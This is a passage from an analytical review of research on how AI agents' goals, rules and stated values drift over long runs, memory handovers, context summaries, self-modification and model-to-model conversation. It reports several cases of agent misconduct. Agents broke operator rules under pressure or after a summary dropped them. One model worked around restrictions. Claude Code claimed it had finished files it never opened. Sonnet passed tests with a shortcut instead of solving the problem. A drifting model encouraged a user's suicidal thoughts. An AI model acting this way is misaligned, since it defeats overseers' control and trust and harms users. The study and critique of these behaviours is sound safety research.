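### Rules against security and privacy

In the coding experiment by Saebo and colleagues, the pressure came from comments planted in the files the agents were editing. For each pair of values, the rule favoured one or the other, and the comments were either present or absent, which gave four conditions. Three models each completed ten runs per condition, with the tasks in random order.

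In one pair, the rule told the agent either to send out full user records, because they were more useful, or to anonymize them. GPT-5 mini's results were as follows.

| Rule in the system prompt | Comments favour the other value | No planted comments |
|---|---|---|
| Send full records (utility) | Nearly complete violation | No violations |
| Anonymize records (privacy) | Almost no violations | Almost no violations |

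When comments are present, the difference between the rows indicates which value the model favours. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy and hardly ever away from it.

The second pair set convenience against security. One rule required agents to write test passwords directly into the source code, and GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke it more and more often as they read warnings against the practice. Agents mostly followed the opposite rule. The third pair concerned payment software, where an agent could either check a user's login again before each sensitive operation or save time by trusting an earlier check. Only GPT-5 mini drifted strongly. It deliberately broke the speed rule in none of its runs at the first step and in all ten at step 9. With so few runs, the true rate at step 9 could plausibly be as low as about 75%.

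The tasks came in random order, so the rise can't be due to harder tasks coming later. It could still be due to pressure rather than time, since an agent at step 9 has read many more comments than an agent at step 1. An agent shown all of the comments at its first step might break the rule immediately. Without a control that tests this, the curve shows that pressure accumulates but is only weak evidence that the length of the run matters.

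### Lost values or an overruled instruction?

In the trading results, agents gave up profit for the environment more readily than they gave up the environment for profit. This also fits the idea that disobedient agents return to their trained values rather than lose them, but Arike and colleagues caution that the two sets of messages may not have been equally persuasive.

The asymmetry could also have an explanation that doesn't involve trained values. One of the strongest comments in the privacy test was a compliance notice stating that outside auditors had found raw personal data and that developers must anonymize all user output immediately. An agent that read this might reasonably infer that its employer had changed the rule. A security team overruling a rule about speed is also more believable than the reverse, so the asymmetry may reflect what agents know about workplaces. Saebo and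 colleagues could test this with equally official comments about a topic where models have no strong preference, such as code style.

Grok Code Fast 1, which moved away from privacy, is a problem for both explanations. It told the user openly that it was exporting records without anonymizing them. It may have had weaker safety training, or it may have given more credit to the analytics team's comments. Neither would mean that it lost a value during the run.

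Inherited history seems to affect agents differently from pressure. After the handover, models continued a drift from profit towards low emissions, while in the reversal test Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit when they should have switched to low emissions. A record can evidently move an agent towards either goal, which fits pattern-matching better than a return to trained values. However, these tests don't isolate the record's effect, because in both of them the messages favoured the same goal as the record.

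The clearest sign of lost values would be an agent that starts to break rules its training supports when nobody has argued for breaking them and there is no bad example to copy. These experiments contain no convincing case of this. The closest is the rise in apparent violations when there were no planted comments, but the model used to judge the transcripts did not confirm it.

### When agents give in

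If longer runs weaken an agent's commitment to its goal, the risk of failure should rise with each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) measured this risk in 84,540 short runs on eight models. It adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or end the run by taking the smaller reward.

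They used survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers developed for studying how long patients live. Its central quantity is the hazard:

h(t) = the probability of giving in at step t, for agents that have not given in before

Averaged over the experimental conditions, 17.6% of agents gave in, including 6.2% at the first step. Over the other 19 steps, an average of about 0.7% of the agents still waiting gave in at each step, so the risk at the first step was much higher than the later average.

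This average combines very different results. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of elevated risk late in the run, while the risk for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku was low and nearly constant. The assigned persona had the largest effect of anything the experimenters varied. At any given step, the odds of giving in were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. In a mix of impulsive and patient characters, the average risk would fall simply because the impulsive ones give in first, so the fall doesn't show that individual agents become steadier.

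The reasons agents gave did change over time. Early on, agents mostly wrote about craving, and later more about costs and benefits or being tired of waiting. Bogdanov and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that models have learned how people talk about self-control, and don't suggest that anything in the model gets tired.

The marshmallow task is a weak test of whether agents keep their goals, because its rules allowed them to take the reward at any time. An agent that did so broke no instruction, and one whose persona craved marshmallows was arguably staying in character. Still, GPT-4o-mini, which drifted most in the trading simulation, almost never gave in here, so an agent's steadiness in one task may be little guide to how steady it is in another.

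*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applied the same methods to conversations in which a user tries to make a model contradict itself. An abrupt change from one prompt to the next sharply raised the risk of inconsistency, but the total change so far lowered it. The study suggests that models adapt, though the same pattern could appear if some conversations were more robust than others.

### Runs that last for hours

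The best evidence on run length comes from a benchmark designed for another purpose. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 to build browser games from a written specification and an empty folder. Each model's median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, and runs averaged about 1,000 model calls. The harness condensed the context several times along the way.

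Bai and colleagues checked whether agents kept to their goal by dividing each run into quarters and sampling up to eight operations from each, such as editing a file. A language model judged whether each operation still served the task. Between 96% and 100% of operations did, depending on the agent, with no decline towards the end. On the largest tasks, both GPT models stayed at 100% in every quarter, and Kimi K3 rose from 84.5% in the first quarter to 96.2% in the last. Most of Kimi K3's violations concerned how it was supposed to work. For example, agents sometimes started coding when asked only for a plan.

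GPT-6.1 Sol drifted from its first plan. In the last quarter of large tasks, only 91.4% of its operations followed that plan. Nearly all of the other operations still served the goal, and they typically belonged to work approved after the plan was written.

This is good evidence that recent agents don't forget what they are building, but weaker evidence that nothing goes wrong in a long run. The sample covers about 8% of operations, so it has roughly a 92% chance of missing any single stray action. The logs come from finished builds, which excludes any run that failed completely. The task also gave the agents no reason to pursue a different goal.

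An agent can also keep its goal without completing the work. The best agent earned 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether its games met the specification. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports that a user asked Claude Code to go through 80 files. It said it had finished all of them but had opened only 11. Cutting corners and misreporting the work may harm the user as much as drift, but a single report can't show whether the agent's tendencies changed during the run.

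Longer runs can fail suddenly. Chen and colleagues' survey of long-running agents describes results from Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents run a vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of confused behaviour, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to the context filling up. They look more like rare failures of competence than a gradual change of goal.

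A harness can also remove the goal itself when it summarizes the context. In the trading and coding experiments, the instructions stayed in the system prompt, where the agent could reread them at every step. Chen's study of summarized contexts found that agents break rules the summary leaves out, mainly rules specific to one deployment. Strong general norms survive, presumably because the model learned them in training. An agent that loses its operator's rules this way would fall back on its trained values, which from outside would look much like the asymmetric drift in the coding experiment. Keeping the rules in a protected system message is safer.

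Agents may overstep in different ways at different points in a run without drifting. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, during the first half of a task agents tended to collect data they had no permission to see, and during the second half they tended to go beyond the scope of the request. But the temptations were placed in the results of earlier, permitted steps, and an agent has to reach the end of its task before it can continue past it. The timing reflects how such tasks unfold and doesn't require any change in the agent.

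### From simulations to deployment

The simulations may exaggerate drift, because few real agents have to choose between two mutually exclusive goals or receive a constant supply of messages against one of them. But they are also short and involve simple choices, so they may understate drift in other ways. Arike and colleagues advise against using their version to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it. Some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested also wrote that they might be in an evaluation, which could have changed how they behaved.

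Developers can observe much longer runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. When OpenAI trained the model to remember them better, it stayed aligned for longer. This is the most direct report that run length matters in real use, but it includes no figures, and it concerns memory for instructions rather than a change in what the model favours.

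OpenAI paused access because of failures of a different kind. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. It was still pursuing its assigned task, so a score that measures only adherence to the assigned goal, like those in the trading simulation, would not have detected the problem.

OpenAI's safety overview reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result compares two models, whereas measuring drift would require comparing the first and last hours of the same runs. OpenAI's system card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so the lower count may partly reflect behaviour that the monitors missed.

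## Do work experience and memory change what an agent says it values?

An agent's opinions can change during a run even if it keeps its assigned goal throughout. The main evidence comes from *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall, Imas and Nguyen, February 2026), an experiment in which repetitive work without useful feedback made models' political answers slightly more radical. When the agents left notes for their successors, the successors' answers shifted too. The experiment measured only what agents said, so it doesn't show whether they would act differently.

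### Worker C

The researchers told each model that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and that its job was to summarize a technical document according to a strict rubric. They varied four conditions.

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | The manager accepts the summary quickly and gives specific feedback, or rejects adequate summaries five or six times without explaining what is wrong |
| Pay | Equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or a preference for a human-operated system |
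| Manager | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

That makes 32 combinations, tested in 3,680 sessions, or 115 per combination on average. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 (in three independent runs), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. At the end of a session, the agent rated political statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe AI. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience. In these, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words most typical of agents that had done the grinding work.

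Grinding work made the models more likely to question whether the system was legitimate. The statement that moved most was "Society needs radical restructuring". Hall, Imas and Nguyen report the size of the effect as Cohen's d, which compares the difference between two averages with the ordinary spread of the scores:

d = (mean after grinding work − mean after light work) / standard deviation

For Sonnet 4.5, d was −0.6, which researchers usually call a medium to large effect. The effect was smaller for the other two models. The raw differences were only 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. If Sonnet's answers moved by 0.3 points, a d of −0.6 implies a standard deviation of half a point, so the effect is large mainly because the model's answers vary so little. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random agent from the grinding condition would score lower than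 a random agent from the light condition about two times in three, so an operator could not reliably tell from one agent's answers which kind of work it had done.

Sonnet shifted towards redistribution and unions, and it was the only model that also became more critical of inequality and more inclined to think that AI companies should treat their models fairly. Its answers were the least progressive to begin with, so they may have had more room to shift in that direction.

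Neither pay nor the manager's behaviour made a big difference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork*, reports that the result surprised Nguyen, who had expected agents to object to working hard for somebody else's benefit. However, the agents learned their pay only after finishing the task, whereas the rejections took up most of the session, so pay might have mattered more if it had come up as often.

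It is also unclear which part of the "grinding" condition produced the effect. Compared with the light condition, it had more rounds of work, more criticism, less explanation and a longer context. A condition with six rounds of helpful criticism would show whether the amount of work matters or only the arbitrary rejection. Hall, Imas and Nguyen call their estimates conservative because five or six rejections is a mild treatment. They may be right, but they didn't vary the number of rejections, so their study doesn't show whether fifty would have a larger effect.

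### What the agents told their successors

In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked each agent to write a brief note for a future instance of itself that would work in a different setting. The note was to record the most important things the agent had "noticed, learned, or realized". New agents then read these notes and did the light version of the work.

On average, agents that inherited a note from a grinding session gave more radical answers, even though their own work was easy. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. One Gemini 3 Pro agent advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for a way to complain in any new environment. If the successor found none, the agent advised it to guard against frustration and carry out the task as given. Because the agent was advising compliance, an operator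 checking the notes for signs of rebellion could easily have approved this one.

Hall, Imas and Nguyen describe the follow-up as preliminary. Their request for a note also invited reflection, whereas an operator would more likely ask for useful techniques. An agent asked how to satisfy the rubric might have written less about its feelings.

The follow-up tested a single handover. In the simple model of compounding errors, let λ be the share of a shift that survives each handover. If all the later work is light, about 3% of the original shift remains after five handovers when λ is 0.5, and all of it remains when λ is 1. The experiment suggests that λ is above zero, but operators of long runs need to know how close it is to 1, and they could learn far more about that from a chain of ten successors than from one.

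### An overworked character

Hall, Imas and Nguyen all explain the shift as role-playing. Hall told Lichtenberg that models learn the role from Reddit, where people complain about both tedious jobs and capitalism, but Imas doubts that anyone could trace it to a single source in so much training text.

The notes provide the best support for this explanation. A description of bad working conditions, with hardly any politics in it, was enough to change a new agent's political answers. This would be expected if the model infers a character from a situation and then infers the character's opinions. A further test would be to give a new agent a dry account of the same conditions written by a human. If that changed the answers equally, the previous agent's complaints would not explain the shift.

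The results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fit less well. A resentful employee would presumably both doubt the system's legitimacy and become more supportive of unions, but these models changed only their answers about legitimacy. They may have adopted a weaker version of the character, or none. Perhaps a session full of arbitrary rejections just makes a model answer the next questions more negatively, whatever they are about. Questions on an unrelated subject, such as space exploration, would help to distinguish this general negativity from the adoption of a character.

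The questionnaire itself may have contributed to the change in the agents' stated values. A reader commenting on *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* objected that a strange work session followed by a political survey looks like an experiment, and that a model that detects this may give the answers the experiment seems to call for. Hall, Imas and Nguyen did find signs in some agents' writing that the agents suspected a test. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because six pointless rejections probably look more like a test than a quick approval does.

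### Do the answers predict what an agent does?

Hall told Lichtenberg that for these agents there is "no gap" between what they say and what they do, and that his group would test this. Until they do, the claim is hard to accept, because Blandfort and Pawar found almost no correlation between how models predicted they would behave and how they did. A model's rating of "Society needs radical restructuring" tells us even less about any particular action than a direct prediction does.

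Hall's research group had not reported such a test in its April 2026 field notes, Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*, which cover other work on agents, including whether models behave differently when they know someone is watching. The original post suggests suitable tasks, such as deciding insurance claims or shortlisting job applicants. If agents decided a hundred borderline insurance claims after either grinding or light work, a higher approval rate after grinding work would show that the work affected conduct. To show that questionnaire answers predict decisions, the researchers would also have to find that, within each group, agents with more radical answers approved more claims. Otherwise, grinding work might be changing both the answers and the decisions without either predicting the other.

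The closest evidence on conduct comes from different research on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that moved most. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns in the model's activations that represent emotions. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then recorded its activations as it read the stories back. The Decoder describes a test in which the model received programming tasks it could not complete honestly. As its attempts failed, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger, and in one case the model used a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the problem. The model cheated more often when the researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern, and less often when they strengthened "calm".

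So repeated failure can come with an internal change that affects what Sonnet does, at least within one session. Anthropic, where the researchers work, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. On this account, an agent's conduct may change even if it is playing a role. But these experiments involved no political questions, and desperation over a failing program probably isn't the same as doubt about the legitimacy of society. An agent might well start cutting corners after six rejections without changing any of its questionnaire answers.

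### How a passing change can last

Suppose the agent managing the investment fund submits a report, and the compliance desk rejects it five times without saying why. The agent writes in its notes that compliance is arbitrary and that asking for reasons is pointless. The next morning, a new session starts with an empty context and reads the notes. It has no record of the exchange, so it can't see that the judgment rests on one report. It submits its own report, gets a rejection, doesn't ask why, and adds to the notes that this confirms the pattern. By the end of the week, the notes contain five entries that agree, all of them stemming from the rejections of the first report.

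If the operator had deleted the notes on the first evening, the agent would have started the next session with no opinion about the compliance desk, but also without anything useful it had learned. Chen and colleagues point out that even a system with a very long context has no long-term memory in any interesting sense if every session starts from nothing. Starting from nothing also keeps such a system from carrying a grievance from one session to the next.

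The file's effect depends largely on how the agent reads it in the next session. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent memory, distinguishes stored facts, which an agent weighs as evidence, from stored preferences, which it applies as standing instructions. A preference can also come to cover more than the user meant. In one example from the survey, an agent gradually comes to treat a user's liking for fast checkout as permission to skip confirmation of purchases. Existing tests of preferences reward an agent for following them more closely, but none rewards it for correctly setting one aside.

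Researchers have begun to measure these steps separately. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies how agents store users' claims in a profile, a memory file or a reusable skill after a first chat. It scores three later answers for whether the agent treats the claim as fact, applies it beyond its original scope, or relies on it more heavily over time. Nobody seems to have used the same scoring on claims that an agent made up itself, like the fund manager's opinion of compliance.

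The type of memory matters too. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether agents remember how a user wants them to behave, such as whether to send messages without being asked. Only written memory files clearly helped. With those files, 54% of the inputs examined contained a relevant preference, while systems that searched past conversations or extracts from them rarely retrieved one. If an agent's attitudes persist in memory the way users' preferences do, a grievance is more likely to survive in a file the agent writes for its successor than in an archive of old transcripts, but such files are also the type of memory that works best for other purposes.

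### Forgotten rules

Agents also behave differently when a summary of their context drops one of their rules. In an example from Chen, an office assistant has a rule against emailing anyone outside the company, so it refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A summary then leaves out the rule, and when someone asks again, the assistant sends the contract.

Chen ran nine tasks of this kind on seven models, and one round of summarizing raised violations from zero to 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. Three other models then read 81 of the summaries and judged whether the rule had survived. Agents broke the rule in 40% of the cases where it had not survived and in none of the cases where it had.

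Chen also tested the effect of restoring the missing rule, using GLM-5.1. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when its summary omitted it, but never when the rule was added back to the same summary. It also committed no violations when given a long context that still contained the rule, so length alone wasn't the problem. In another test, Chen changed which model wrote the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, although each figure comes from only 15 episodes.

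These agents were still willing to obey. Without the rule, they mostly acted as they would have if they had never been given it. When given no rule, the seven models took the action it prohibited in 47% of episodes, since sending a contract to a lawyer is normally helpful. DeepSeek-V4 took that action more often after summarizing than with no rule, at 59% against 37%. Chen suggests that the summary made the pending request look routine, but with 27 episodes in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

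Summarizing raised violations of company policies, such as writing only in English, by 50 percentage points, and violations of general safety norms by 6 points. It had no effect on agents' refusal to disclose a customer's social security number or turn off security logs. Violations increased with repeated summarizing, from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

If an operator plotted those violations against time, the curve would look like drift. The operator could check whether it was by recording whether the rule was still in the context at each violation. Chen had the harness restore the rules word for word after each summary, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations to zero. Agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions they were given.

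That remedy doesn't apply to the agents in the overwork experiment, because they had never been told what to think about unions and so had no lost rule to restore. Testing whether an agent's values have changed requires keeping all its instructions in its context and giving it a choice that those instructions don't determine.

### Agents that rewrite their own memory, tools or weights

Some agents modify themselves to improve. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects safety. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from them. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this process to 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies,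 it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests.

The agent's instructions were intact, so this failure differs from losing a rule. The weights had not changed either, and the same model's refusal rate without the notes was 99.4%. Perhaps pages of advice on solving programming problems make any new request look like another problem to solve. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, refusals rose to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss. It would help to know how an equally long text without strategies affects the refusal rate.

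An agent with memory can also learn the wrong lesson from success. In 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, Shao and colleagues gave models a history in which a shortcut had earned good ratings, followed by a request for which the shortcut was harmful. One medical agent had learned that reassurance pleased patients, and recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Models with these histories took harmful actions in about 72% of cases on average, and models without memory never did. The researchers wrote the histories, so the figure shows how easily a bad history can mislead an agent but is little evidence of how often agents acquire one.

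They also let a customer service agent build up its own history over 100 rounds, and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Shortly before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. Ten requests is a small test, but the sudden change counts against the idea that erosion has to be gradual. An operator who had checked the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

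Behaviour can get worse even though the model's own tendencies stay the same. Shao and colleagues had software optimize the workflow of another coding agent, meaning the order in which it generates and combines answers. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and chose among them, with a preference for more detailed ones. If each answer were independently a refusal 36.3% of the time, and the workflow picked any answer that complied, the whole system would refuse only when all three did:

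0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the observed figure. The three answers to one request are probably not fully independent, but the calculation shows that selection alone could account for nearly all of the fall.

Failures with tools also look more like carelessness than new values. When Shao and colleagues gave models public code with malicious parts hidden in it, the best model declined to turn it into a tool only 7% of the time. The same model declined 69% of the time when instructed to assess the code's safety first. An agent built by Free Systems had a good reason to change its behavior. It forecast events on a prediction market and revised its own code every night. It became more accurate by learning to copy the market price, because its forecasts had been wrong whenever they differed from that price. This made it useless as a forecaster, but nothing suggests that its goal had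 changed.

Changes to the weights are the hardest to reverse. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on coding problems they had generated. All of them became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, and the decline was gradual in the models tracked over 200 training steps. One model gave safe responses 59.5% of the time after self-training, and extra safety training raised this only to 62.75%. Clearing the context and deleting the notes would not undo such changes, so the operator would need a copy of the old weights.

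## Where models settle when they talk only to each other

When two copies of a model talk freely with no task, they usually fall into a pattern typical of that model within about 30 turns. Some exchange blessings, some exchange emoji, and two copies of GPT 5.2 kept revising a form that neither could fill in. The pattern mostly affects style and subject, but it also affects what the models say they believe. There is little evidence that it makes them more dangerous. It is clearer that they stop doing anything useful. Most of these conversations last only 20 to 60 messages, which is short compared with long autonomous runs.

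### Leaving the assistant behind

Models sometimes drop their usual persona during a single conversation. In 2024, Li and colleagues had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself and, according to Ko and Geiping's summary, found significant drift within eight rounds. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues showed how to track such drift inside a model.

They had three open models answer the same 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, from a reviewer to a ghost. With five system prompts per character, this gave 1,200 answers for each. The models also answered the questions as themselves. A separate language model picked out the answers in which the model had fully taken on its role. The researchers then averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other:

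v = (average activation as the assistant) − (average activation across the characters)

The result, v, is a direction among the model's possible activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. To place a new reply on this axis, they averaged its activations into a single list of numbers, h, and computed

position = h · v

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A high position means the model's activations resemble those it has when it acts as the assistant, while a low one means they look more like those of a model playing somebody else.

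Changing a model's position also changes its behaviour. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from. It named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. When they asked again after pushing its activations away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo.

To test how models shift in ordinary use, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed in their usual range when they helped with coding or writing. They moved furthest in conversations that resembled therapy and philosophical discussions about AI. A model tended to move away from its assistant persona when the user disclosed painful feelings or demanded that it examine its own nature or describe its experience. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept it close to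 that persona.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. A person could therefore probably return a model to its usual behavior by asking for help with a spreadsheet. When two copies of a model talk to each other, no person is there to do this, and each message comes from a copy that has read the same conversation and may have moved just as far. If one copy asks what it is like to be an AI, that question is among the most likely to move the other further.

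In one case, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from its assistant persona while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within the normal range prevented this. In a larger test, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role for one turn and then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance from the persona therefore accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Much of the rest could depend on which character the model had become.

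### Spiritual bliss

The best-known result from self-play, in which two instances of the same model talk to each other, comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025). Anthropic connected two instances and told them little more than that they could pursue whatever they wanted. The instances first asked about each other's consciousness, then thanked each other profusely, and then turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty messages meant as silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

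Anthropic reports that in 90% to 100% of conversations, the models quickly began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. It says only that most conversations had reached spiritual themes by 30 turns. People often overstate how common this spiritual ending was. Ko and Geiping, for example, give a figure of over 90% for the whole progression.

Claude also entered this state in automated safety tests that gave it a task or a role, within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. In one conversation, another model was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Claude began by planning a criminal network with dead drops and laundered cryptocurrency, and ended by writing short lines in the style of Zen Buddhism. The attractor derailed a harmful task in this case, but it could presumably derail a useful one just as easily.

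Later Claude models settle into different patterns. In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of 200 such conversations per model in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Long strings of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended by sending single emoji back and forth. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two instances were still coherent at the end but kept repeating themselves about why they could not finish. Anthropic evidently changed the patterns its models settle into, whether or not it meant to, but the models still settle into one.

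Lopez-Sola and colleagues, however, report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaches spiritual bliss, as do Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. The disagreement is probably about definitions. One of their Sonnet conversations ended in "profound gratitude and peaceful silence", which fits their description of bliss but not Anthropic's, which includes capitals and infinity symbols. Their method may also overcount bliss. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort each conversation into one of six phases, and its instructions described bliss as a documented tendency of conversations between AIs. It had no option for conversations that fit none of the six.

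Two copies of Grok 4.3 spent the end of their conversation following an invented lawsuit through hearings, appeals and sanctions. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes how GPT 5.2 tends to start building things. In its example, two copies had reached version 3.1 of a "Growth Contract", and each was asking the other for personal details that neither had.

### Why two copies would spiral

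The usual explanation is amplification. Developers train a model to be slightly warmer or more curious than the text it is replying to, which is pleasant when it is talking to a person. In self-play, each copy adds warmth to a message that already contains the other's. Scott Alexander makes this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, comparing the pattern to a game of Chinese whispers with AI-generated pictures. As in the simple model of compounding errors, a bias too small to notice in one reply can determine where the conversation ends up. If every reply were 5% more effusive than the message before it, the 60th message would be about 18 times as effusive as the first.

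The Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish discussed this explanation in the interview *Claude Finds God*. Bowman thought it was about right. Fish was not surprised that two copies of a model would go to an extreme, but he had not expected the same extreme nearly every time. A model has many small biases, and amplification doesn't explain why this one dominates.

One of the interviewers raised a better objection. If each copy exaggerates the other, the conversations should become more and more manic, but after the manic phase they grow quiet, and then the messages become nearly empty. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation doesn't predict this. The conversations pass through distinct phases, and during each one a person might have predicted more of the same.

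The missing part of the explanation may be that the copies have no way to leave. Bowman observed that models reach a natural stopping point on whatever subject they are given, then start to express gratitude for the conversation. When Anthropic let instances of Opus 4 end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically after discussing consciousness and thanking each other but before any spiritual exchange. Mythos Preview's circular talk about finishing seems to come from the same problem. On this account, amplification makes the goodbyes extravagant, and the conversation goes quiet because the models have nothing left to say. This doesn't explain the 13% of safety tests in which Claude still had a task, unless Claude had come to treat the task as finished.

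Two different models can also amplify each other. The post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 that escalated into increasingly ornate language about "cosmic comedy". Its author thinks such loops are typical when models have no particular instructions and nothing introduces variety. A working agent gets some variety from its environment, such as a failed test or a new price, which may be why bliss was much rarer in Anthropic's task-based tests than in its free conversations.

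### Model against model

Ko and Geiping compared self-play with conversations between different models to find out how each model behaves by default and how much a different partner changes that behavior. In their 20-turn debates on 20 controversial social and policy topics, one speaker was assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Both received the same kind of brief, which gave reasons for their side from ProCon.org.

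They used a separate program to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. From each embedding they subtracted the average for that topic, so that what remained reflected how the reply differed from others on the same topic. They then looked at where each model's final replies fell.

Their basin separation score compares the distance between models with the spread within one model. Let W(A) be the average squared distance of model A's final replies from their own centre, and let d²(A,B) be the average squared distance between A's final replies and B's. The score is

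S(A) = d²(A,B) / W(A), for whichever other model B gives the smallest value

Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour's. All eight models in the comparison passed, from Nemotron at 1.50 to Gemini Flash at 4.08. But every model has to pass, whatever the data look like. If g is the distance between the centres of the two regions, then

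d²(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + g²

so S(A) is always at least 1. Two models whose replies were spread in exactly the same way around the same centre would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. This doesn't show that their regions overlap, because the score also depends on how spread out the neighbour is, and in 384 dimensions two regions can be separate even when their centres are fairly close. It does mean that the score is poor evidence of separation.

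The controls are better evidence. The pattern also appeared without the debating roles, so the roles didn't create it. Selected debates returned to comparable regions when the researchers repeated them with three random seeds, which control the randomness in a model's output. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found something similar in conversations without a debate topic. The model's identity accounted for 43% of the variation along one of the two main directions in their embeddings over whole conversations, and 72% from turn 20 onwards. That direction captures only about 7% of the total variation between messages, but one would expect this rise if each model were moving toward its own region.

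When different models debated, they usually ended closer together than their self-play endings were, but the amount varied widely. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68% of the gap between their self-play endings, whereas Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved along the line from its own self-play ending to its partner's, where 0 means it didn't move and 1 means it reached its partner's ending. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67, Nemotron 0.59 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.27. Every partner moved further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards it, although the difference was negligible with Qwen 3.5.

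If a model's endings vary from run to run, some of this movement would appear even if the models had no influence on each other. The line starts at one particular ending, which will often be unusual in some way. The next run will probably end nearer the model's average, and the partner's ending is likely to lie in that direction too, so the return to average counts as movement towards the partner. A model with more variable endings would therefore look more easily influenced, and Haiku's low figure may partly reflect consistency rather than resistance.

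An independent measure suggests that the influence is real. Ko and Geiping had another language model rate every reply for eight traits. In self-play, Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model (0.33, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5). Models that debated Haiku began to do this more, and models paired with GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini Flash Lite became more flattering. In Anthropic's own tests, the conversation itself was also the main subject in half of Haiku 4.5's free conversations.

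### Style, stance or value?

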